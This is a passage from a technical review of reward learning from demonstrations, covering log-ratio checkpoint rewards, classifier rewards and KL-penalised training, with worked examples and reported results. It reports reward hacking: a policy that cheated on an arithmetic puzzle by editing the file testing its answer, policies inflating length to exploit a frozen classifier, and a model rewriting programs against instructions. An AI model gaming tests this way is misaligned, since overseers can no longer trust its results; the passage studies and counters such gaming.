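### Fine-tuning as reward learning

Zhang and colleagues start from the log ratio because it measures the change from the base model to the fine-tuned one. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) starts from $\log p_s$ alone and argues that supervised fine-tuning has already learned a reward.

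Suppose the model chooses each token $y_t$ to maximise total reward plus entropy, and call the prompt plus the tokens so far the state $s_t$. Let $Q(s_t,y_t)$ be the reward for a token plus the value of the state it leads to, and let $V(s_t) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s_t,a)}$ be the value of a state. The best policy has $\log p_s(y_t|s_t) = Q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_t)$. Since $Q(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + V(s_{t+1})$, it follows that

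$$\log p_s(y_t|s_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

When we add this up over a response, all the values cancel except the one at the start, so the log probability of the response is its total reward minus that starting value, which depends only on the prompt. This is a case of potential-based shaping, where adding the change in some function of the state to a reward doesn't alter the best policy. Li, Vu and colleagues conclude that $\log p_s$ is a valid reward for each token. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a special case of inverse Q-learning, an existing method for inverse reinforcement learning.

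The derivation is correct but shows less than it seems to, because any language model satisfies the equation for some reward. We can pick any $V$ that is zero at the end and solve for $r$. The total is always $\log p_s$ plus a constant, which is the density reward with the fine-tuned model in place of the demonstrator. Fine-tuning doesn't determine $V$ either, since adding the same number to all of a network's next-token logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. It is therefore unsurprising that performance fell when Li, Vu and colleagues put a $V$ computed from the logits back into the reward. For Mistral-7B, the win rates dropped by 7 to 9 percentage points.

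They also guarantee that if training raises the estimated reward by $m$, the true reward rises by at least $m$ minus $2H$ times the largest error at any single token, where $H$ is the maximum response length. With 200 tokens and a largest error of 0.05 nats, the deduction is 20 nats. The largest error will usually be on an improbable token and far bigger than 0.05 nats, so the guarantee is of little use in practice.

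### What subtracting a baseline does

Like any density reward, $\log p_s$ favours short responses, so a policy trained on it alone can improve its score by stopping early. If ending the response is always the most likely next step, the best policy ends it immediately.

Generic text has a similar advantage. Suppose the fine-tuned model can continue an answer with ten tokens of stock phrasing, each with probability 0.95, or ten tokens of specific detail, each with probability 0.3. Their log probabilities are -0.5 and -12.0, so the stock phrase scores much higher. Subtracting the baseline model's log probability removes this advantage, because text that both models give the same probability then scores 0. If the baseline also gives each stock token 0.95 but gives each specific token only 0.2, the stock phrase scores 0 and the detail scores 4.1.

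Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability from an earlier checkpoint, $p_{\text{mid}}$, saved after the model has seen half of the fine-tuning examples. This second subtraction depends on which token the policy picks, so it isn't shaping and can change which responses score best.

The baseline checkpoint takes the negative generator's place in the ratio, and the choice of baseline determines what the reward leaves out. The advice on choosing a good noise distribution doesn't apply here, because it is about sampling error, and a reward computed directly from two checkpoints has none.

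To see the effect in the four-response example, suppose the first half of fine-tuning mainly taught the model to answer in an assistant's format. Halfway through, it writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10. The possible rewards are then:

| Response | No baseline | Halfway checkpoint | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.80 | 0.59 | 3.11 |
| B | -1.20 | 0.18 | 1.32 |
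| C | -1.61 | -0.69 | 0.00 |
| D | -3.00 | -0.69 | -2.64 |
| Lead of A over B (style) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Lead of B over C (correctness) | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.32 |

Correctness counts about twice as much as style with the halfway checkpoint, but less than style with the base model. The halfway reward no longer distinguishes a wrong answer from a failure to answer, because the second half of fine-tuning halved the probability of both. This matters little if the policy rarely fails to answer. The numbers would be different if the model had learned in a different order. If fine-tuning changed every log ratio at the same steady rate, using the checkpoint would only rescale the base-model reward.

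### Why halfway

Li, Vu and colleagues describe the reward as measuring what the model gained late in fine-tuning. They use the halfway checkpoint partly because an early one makes the rewards large and variable, while a late one is so similar to the fine-tuned model that little signal remains. When they varied the checkpoint, performance peaked near the middle of fine-tuning for each of four base models.

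*DreOPD* (2026) makes a different recommendation for flow-matching models, which generate data by transforming random noise. It agrees that a baseline close to the better model gives a weak contrast, but suggests using a slightly degraded baseline to enlarge it. A larger contrast helps only if it consists of differences worth rewarding, since multiplying the reward by a constant would also make it larger.

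The length problem is another reason to prefer a nearby baseline. If two checkpoints are close, halving the log ratios between them halves the differences the reward is meant to detect, but it cuts the average reward per token to about a quarter, because that average is a KL divergence, which shrinks with the square of the log ratios. The bonus for writing more therefore shrinks relative to the useful signal. This may be why Li, Vu and colleagues could reward each token without the runaway length that Zhang and colleagues saw with a base-model baseline, although the two groups also used different data and training algorithms.

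Li, Vu and colleagues used 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset and had GPT-4o compare each trained model with the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval prompts, counting ties as half a win, so 50% means no improvement. GSIL is Xiao and colleagues' self-imitation method.

| Base model | Halfway baseline, reward at each token | Halfway baseline, reward at the end | No baseline | GSIL |
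|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% | 60.3% |

Removing the baseline lowered win rates by 10 to 20 points on all three prompt sets used to measure them, and left the models level with fine-tuning or worse. This is the clearest result in either paper. The lead over GSIL is smaller, usually a few points. The win rates aren't adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gains here too.

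Giving the whole reward at the end of the response instead of token by token severely hurt Mistral but barely hurt the other models. In theory, the two methods give the same update on average, because the reward from earlier tokens doesn't depend on the next token. Token-level rewards only make the update less noisy. The Mistral result suggests that this noise can matter a great deal in practice.

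Both checkpoints should also come from the same model. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a log-ratio reward from a larger teacher. Using the teacher before its reinforcement learning as the baseline gave better results in mathematics and coding than using the small model itself. A ratio between unrelated models includes every difference in their knowledge and behavior, most of which has nothing to do with the training the developer wants to measure. For example, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* shows that the log ratio between the Llama and Gemma base models reflects a difference in values that also appears in reward models built on them.

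### Can this reward improve on fine-tuning?

As the previous section explained, this reward can't capture anything in the demonstrations that fine-tuning failed to learn. If the reward and a KL penalty towards the base model have equal weight in training, the best policy is the fine-tuned model itself, so any improvement on that model must come from another source.

One source is selection, in which the developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest checkpoint reward. In the four-response example, the fine-tuned model is right 75% of the time. With four samples, the selected answer is right whenever at least one of them is, which is 99.6% of the time. That beats the demonstrator's 90%, even though the reward contains less information than the demonstrations. Selection works here because fine-tuning raised the probability of both correct answers more than that of the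 wrong one. Where fine-tuning raised the wrong answer's probability more, selection would make the mistake more common.

Yang and colleagues observed a modest version of this with teachers trained by reinforcement learning. A student trained with equal weights averaged 46.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, about the same as its teacher's 46.0%. Increasing the weight on the log ratio by a quarter raised the student to 48.0%, while another 100 steps of ordinary training raised the teacher only to 46.9%. Increasing the weight by half could make training unstable and reduce accuracy. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) shows that scaling up a log ratio by a fixed factor can move substantial probability to tokens the teacher rarely predicts, even if the ratio is accurate on average.

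Zhang and colleagues point to two other advantages. The model trains on its own responses, and it can use prompts that have no written demonstration. Li, Vu and colleagues' experiments support the first, since they used the same prompts in both stages and still improved on fine-tuning. The gain could come from correcting mistakes that arise only in the model's own text, or merely from making its most probable responses more frequent. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes the most probable tokens more frequent, without further training. Li, Vu and colleagues found that their models outperformed the fine-tuned model at several temperatures, but they changed the temperature of both models together, so a fine-tuned model sampled at a lower temperature might still close part of the gap.

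In theory, new prompts are clearly better if the model has memorised its demonstrations. Suppose a prompt's only demonstration was, by chance, the wrong answer C, and the fine-tuned model repeats it half the time and otherwise answers as usual. C's probability rises to 0.60 and B's falls to 0.15, so C's reward is 1.10 and B's is 0.63. Reinforcement learning on that prompt would then favour the wrong answer. A new prompt avoids this problem because the fine-tuned model has no memorised answer to repeat.

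The evidence for new prompts is weaker. Zhang and colleagues improved Mistral's average by about 2.5 points when few of the second-stage prompts resembled the fine-tuning data. The improvement was about 3.0 points after they added the 9,000 demonstrations on UltraFeedback prompts, and 1.9 points when they mixed those with 40,000 other examples. The reward therefore worked on new prompts, but seemed to work slightly better on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data. None of these runs repeated the second stage on the original prompts, so they don't show how much the new prompts contributed.

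Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that a log ratio can be more useful than the model it came from. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, and used the log ratio between the two checkpoints to train a 7-billion-parameter model that was already better than either. The larger model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. When they trained it to imitate the improved small model instead, its accuracy fell to about 50%. Subtracting one checkpoint's log probabilities from the other's had removed weaknesses that both shared and kept what training had changed. However, their small model learned from a signal based on checking answers, and a model fine-tuned on demonstrations may have changed mostly in style.

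Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li, Vu and colleagues compared the checkpoint reward with a reward classifier trained on the demonstrations. The natural test would be to add the two rewards, using samples from the fine-tuned model as the classifier's negatives so that it estimates the missing term $\log(p_d/p_s)$. If the sum worked better than the checkpoint reward alone, fine-tuning must have failed to learn something useful from the demonstrations.

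## Training a policy on the reward

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between rewards, the reference policy and the weight of the KL penalty. A developer who knows these and the negative generator can work out which policy the training moves toward.

### Where KL-penalised training leads

For one prompt, training with penalty weight $\beta$ maximises

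$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Writing out the KL divergence and taking $\beta$ outside gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log p_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - \log\pi(y|x)\Big].$$

Now define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The first two terms in the bracket equal $\log\pi^* + \log Z$, so

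$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, as *Escaping the Verifier* proves in the same way. With a ratio reward it becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_d(y|x)}{p_n(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the negative generator is also the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_n$ cancel and leave the demonstration distribution $p_d$. Xiao and colleagues note that $Z$ is then 1, because it is the sum of $p_d$.

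This holds for any model in the two roles. A developer can use the base model for both or the fine-tuned model for both, and the training target is $p_d$ either way. The two rewards are very different, but each exactly corrects its own reference policy. The choice of negatives still affects how accurately the reward is estimated. With 1,000 samples of each kind, the standard error of A's reward was 0.22 for base-model negatives and 0.04 for fine-tuned-model negatives. An error of that size changes A's odds against the other responses by about 25% in the first case and 4% in the second.

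Supervised fine-tuning has the same target. The results can still differ when the model can't represent $p_d$ exactly, because fine-tuning then spreads probability more widely, as Finn and colleagues argued.

### When the negative generator is not the reference

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model and use it as the reference. If their classifier learned from base-model negatives, the cancellation fails. It also fails the other way round. The table gives the best policies for the four-response example at $\beta = 1$:

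| Response | Demonstrations | Base-model negatives, fine-tuned reference | Fine-tuned-model negatives, base reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.917 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.076 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Correct (A or B) | 90% | 99% | 32% |

Rearranging the formula explains both columns. The first mismatch gives a policy proportional to $p_d \cdot (p_s/p_{\text{base}})$, which counts the effect of fine-tuning twice. Fine-tuning made A 22.5 times more likely, so A ends up far above the demonstrator's rate. The second gives $p_d \cdot (p_{\text{base}}/p_s)$, which divides out the effect of fine-tuning. That reward covers only the difference from the demonstrator that remained after fine-tuning, but the base model also needed the changes fine-tuning had made.

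Changing the penalty weight can partly correct either mismatch. With base-model negatives and the fine-tuned reference, $\beta = 5$ gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.01, very close to the demonstrator's. For the opposite mismatch, $\beta = 0.25$ gives 0.41, 0.52, 0.05 and 0.01. This policy is correct 94% of the time but prefers B to A. Dividing the reward by 0.25 also multiplies its errors by four. A developer can't calculate the right weight beforehand, because $p_d$ is unknown, and would have to try several and compare the results.

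### When overshooting helps

The overshooting policy imitates the demonstrator poorly. The KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy is 0.45 nats, compared with 0.085 for the fine-tuned model it started from. But the policy is right 99% of the time and the demonstrator only 90%, so a developer who cares more about correct answers than close imitation may prefer it.

Overshooting amplifies the changes that fine-tuning made. In the main example, fine-tuning taught both correctness and style, so the policy almost stops writing B, even though B is also correct. The earlier fine-tuned model learned correctness but not style, so the same mismatch gives the four answers probabilities of about 0.61, 0.38, 0.005 and almost zero. This policy rarely makes mistakes and still writes both kinds of correct answer.

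A developer can also overshoot with matched models by lowering $\beta$. With the main example's fine-tuned model in both roles and $\beta = 0.5$, the policy is correct 96% of the time. Self-Rewarding PPO does something similar when it starts from the fine-tuned model and rewards further change in the same direction as fine-tuning.

Overshooting is justified only if quality keeps improving in that direction. If the demonstrator and the model differ mostly in style, pushing further mostly exaggerates the style. Overshooting also magnifies errors in the estimated ratio, so a small overshoot, checked against an independent measure of quality, is easier to defend than a large one.

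### The logit, log D and −log(1 − D)

The results so far use the logit as the reward. Some methods use $\log D$ and others use $-\log(1-D)$. The logit is the sum of the two. With base-model negatives, the three rewards are:

| Response | Logit | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | -0.03 | 3.43 |
| B | 1.32 | -0.24 | 1.56 |
| C | -0.80 | -1.17 | 0.37 |
| D | -4.25 | -4.26 | 0.01 |
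| Lead of A over B | 2.08 | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| Lead of B over C | 2.12 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

The reward $\log D$ can't rise above zero, so it gives nearly equal rewards to responses that the classifier already rates as likely demonstrations. It shrinks A's lead over B by a factor of ten but still penalizes response D heavily. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ can't fall below zero, so it gives C and response D nearly equal rewards, but it separates the best responses clearly. If A and B differ only in style, $\log D$ happens to have an advantage, because it makes B's lead over C more than four times A's lead over B.

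Neither $-\log(1-D)$ nor $\log D$, used as a fixed reward, brings the policy to the demonstration distribution. With matched models and $\beta = 1$, $-\log(1-D)$ multiplies $p_n$ by $(p_d+p_n)/p_n$, so the best policy is an equal mixture of demonstrations and negatives. When the base model generates the negatives, this policy is correct only 50% of the time, compared with 53% for $\log D$. Using $D$ itself as the reward gives 19%, because $D$ lies between 0 and 1 and so, at $\beta = 1$, can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of $e$.

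PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, uses $\log D$. This form is popular for generative adversarial networks (GANs) because it gives the generator stronger gradients early in training. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that this reason doesn't apply to PARED. In a GAN, the gradient flows through the classifier into the generator, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the reward's value.

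### Why a fixed reward stops working

The training data don't determine the logit of a response that differs from both the demonstrations and the negatives. If such responses score too highly, the policy will learn to produce them during reinforcement learning.

The KL penalty gives limited protection against classifier errors. Suppose the reference policy writes some odd response once in a billion samples, and the classifier mistakenly gives it a logit of 20. With matched models and $\beta = 1$, the response's weight in the formula is $10^{-9}e^{20}$, or about 0.49, while all the ordinary responses together have a weight of 1. The optimal policy would write the odd response about a third of the time.

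A bounded reward such as $D$ prevents this at $\beta = 1$, but published methods use much weaker penalties. PARED sets $\beta$ to 0.01, and the two other methods described below use 0.001 or no penalty. At 0.01, a difference of 0.5 in $D$ counts as 50 nats, which outweighs odds of a billion to one.

A fixed reward causes problems even where the classifier is exactly right, because it measures how the demonstrations differ from the model that generated the negatives. After the policy has corrected that difference, moving further in the same direction still increases the reward. With the fine-tuned model in both roles, A's logit is only 0.29 higher than B's. Dividing by $\beta = 0.01$ turns this into 29 nats, so the optimal policy produces A almost every time. Training usually stops long before this optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

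### PARED with a frozen and a refitted classifier

Wiliński and colleagues tested this directly. PARED's eight features are length, the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and the proportions of five topics. Each audience, adults and children, has its own classifier.

The classifiers' AUC, the chance that a random demonstration outscores a random negative, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. Yet best-of-16 selection won only 58.2% of comparisons. The win rate was 54.1% for adults, with a confidence interval that includes 50%, and 62.7% for children.

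A control experiment suggests why the AUC was misleadingly high. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the demonstration instructions and one without, the AUC fell to 0.676, from 0.875 in the original comparison pooled over audiences. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from comparing two different models.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, starting from either the instruction-tuned model or a version fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations. They either froze the classifier after its first fit or refitted it before each policy update, with half the weight on the original data and half on the policy's recent responses and their matching demonstrations.

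When the policy started from the fine-tuned model, the frozen reward failed badly. Average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC on held-out prompts fell to 0.076, so the reward, which was meant to recognise the demonstrator, scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations about 92% of the time.

This happened because the classifier gave positive weights to length and its square for both audiences. Together, these two terms add about 2.4 to a response's logit for adults and 2.1 for children when its length grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Products of length with other features also affect the total, but the policy could clearly raise its reward by writing more. With refitting, length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54.

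The table gives win rates against the instruction-tuned model, leaving out ties:

| Features | Starting model | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Instruction-tuned | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Instruction-tuned | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward with length undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning. The policy trained on the refitted reward beat the one trained on the frozen reward in 84.2% of direct comparisons. Without length as a feature, refitting made little difference. A developer who can spot and remove the shortcut may therefore be able to keep a fixed reward. That was possible here because the reward had eight named inputs, which a classifier that reads the full text does not have.

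When training started from the instruction-tuned model, the runaway growth did not happen, and a direct comparison of the two resulting policies was inconclusive, at 53.4% for refitting. The experiment shows only that a frozen reward can fail badly.

Other results limit what PARED shows about learning from demonstrations. Two of its features are another model's quality scores, so part of the reward doesn't come from the demonstrations. The researchers also trained policies on the plain average of those two scores. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, the plain average gave 73.8%, well below PARED's 85.8%, so learning how to combine the features was useful there. With Gemma 3-4B, the plain average did better, at 75.9% against 61.8% for PARED.

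The automated judge may also favour longer responses or a particular style. The confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, but not from variation between training runs.

### Where refitting leads

With refitting, the negatives come from the current policy $\pi$, so the ideal logit is $\log p_d - \log\pi$. If training settles down, the policy must be the best response to its own reward:

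$$\pi \propto p_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p_d}{\pi}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi \propto p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;p_d^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the geometric average of the reference policy and the demonstrations. With the fine-tuned model as reference, it gives 0.53, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.02, which is only part of the way from the reference to the demonstrations. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is almost exactly $p_d$. A fixed ratio reward therefore needs a penalty weight of 1 to reach the demonstrations, while a refitted one needs a weight close to zero. The small weights in published methods make sense for refitted rewards but are risky for a fixed one.

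The form of the reward also matters less for the policy that training aims for. Let $\rho = p_d/\pi$, whose average over the policy's responses is 1. The logit, $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$ and $D$ are all concave functions of $\rho$, so by Jensen's inequality the average of each is at most its value at $\rho = 1$, and reaches that value only when $\pi = p_d$. The forms still differ during training. For example, when the update holds the classifier fixed, as is usual, only the logit's update exactly follows the gradient of the corresponding divergence.

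Sun and van der Schaar (2024) derive the logit reward with current-policy negatives but avoid the method in practice because adversarial training is unstable and computationally demanding. A common safeguard is to keep some negatives from earlier policies, so that the policy can't return to exploitative behavior that the classifier no longer penalizes.

Keeping old negatives changes the policy that training settles on, though. PARED permanently gives half the negatives' weight to samples from the starting model. Suppose that model is the fine-tuned one, the classifier is ideal and the KL penalty is negligible. Even if the policy matched the demonstrator, half the negatives' weight would still be on samples from the fine-tuned model, so the reward would still favour A and penalise C and D. Training settles only when the policy writes A 72% of the time, B 28%, and C and D never, which again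 overshoots the demonstrator but in this case is useful.

Something similar may have happened in PARED. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the policy's features moved further from the demonstrations, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, even as its win rate improved. The restricted classifier and the judge's preferences could also explain that result.

### Combining the reward with a correctness check

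*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses current-policy negatives for tasks where a program can check the answer. Its method, VARL, gives a response zero reward if it fails the check and $D$ if it passes. The classifier trains only on responses that pass, so it doesn't use capacity to recognise wrong answers.

They chose $D$ over the logit because the logit can be negative. When the negatives come from the fine-tuned model that learned correctness but not style, the correct answer B has a logit of -0.92, while a wrong answer that fails the check gets zero. The policy would therefore learn to produce wrong answers over B. With $D$, the rewards are 0.80 for A, 0.29 for B and zero for responses C and D. The check thus stops C from outranking B, as it did under the ratio reward alone.

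One experiment trained a model to repair faulty Python programs, with human repairs as demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model made small changes like the human ones. A model trained on the check alone reached similar accuracy by rewriting programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training on the classifier alone produced small changes but no gain in accuracy, because the classifier had learned what human repairs look like but not whether a repair works.

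The clearest evidence for fresh negatives comes from another experiment, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model on the test result alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time, whether the KL penalty weight was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared briefly around step 30 and then faded. The researchers hypothesize that once cheating became common, the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of generated text, which a frozen classifier couldn't have done.

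About 10% of the demonstrations in this task cheated too. A policy that matched them perfectly would have cheated at roughly that rate, so matching alone doesn't explain the 1%.

One explanation for the KL penalty's failure is that the penalty for cheating is much smaller than the reward. If the reference policy cheats 1% of the time, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence from it of only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.046, while the reward for passing the test is 1. This explanation is simpler than that of Damani and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the penalty working token by token while cheating is a property of the whole response. As shown earlier, token-level divergences add up to the divergence between whole responses.

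Training can be unstable even with fresh negatives. In a story-writing experiment, a classifier that read the full stories relied heavily on length, and the policy's responses swung between longer and shorter as the classifier and policy adapted to each other. Giving the classifier short summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier. VARL also trains the classifier for 20 steps before the policy starts, and skips classifier updates when the classifier's accuracy on the latest responses is 80% or more.

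### A classifier that reasons

The classifier in VARL's bug-fixing experiment didn't teach the policy correctness, but a classifier with a different design can. In RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier*, one language model serves as both policy and classifier. The classifier reads a question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons in writing, and then picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the classifier picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie.

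When negatives come from the current policy, the classifier's task gets harder as the policy approaches the demonstrator. Eventually even an ideal classifier that sees one answer at a time can only guess which of them produced it, so the reward becomes mostly noise. A classifier that compares answers side by side can declare a tie instead, which gives the policy a steady reward.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models on an arithmetic puzzle, on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, and on poetry, where GPT-5 compared each poem with a published one:

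| Training | Puzzle, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | not applicable |

RARO came close to the answer checker on the puzzle and recovered part of the checker's advantage on DeepMath. When the classifier had to answer without reasoning first, it always declared a tie, and accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 35.9%, about the same as fine-tuning. A classifier that can work out whether an answer is right can therefore reward correctness as well as style. Results on the mathematical tasks may overstate how well the method works, since the classifier sees the correct answer, though it isn't told which one that is.

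Keeping old negatives helped here as well. Half of the classifier's comparisons came from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, accuracy fell to 35.4%, and the classifier's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps. The researchers think the policy was cycling through tricks that the classifier could no longer detect. Even with the store, rewards oscillated on poetry, although quality still trended upwards.

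Refitting the classifier adds less time per step than one might expect, because the policy and the classifier share a model. Each step took 15% longer than training with an answer checker on the puzzle and 32% longer on DeepMath. On the puzzle, RARO also needed more steps to reach similar accuracy, because the classifier has to learn to tell the answers apart before its reward is useful.
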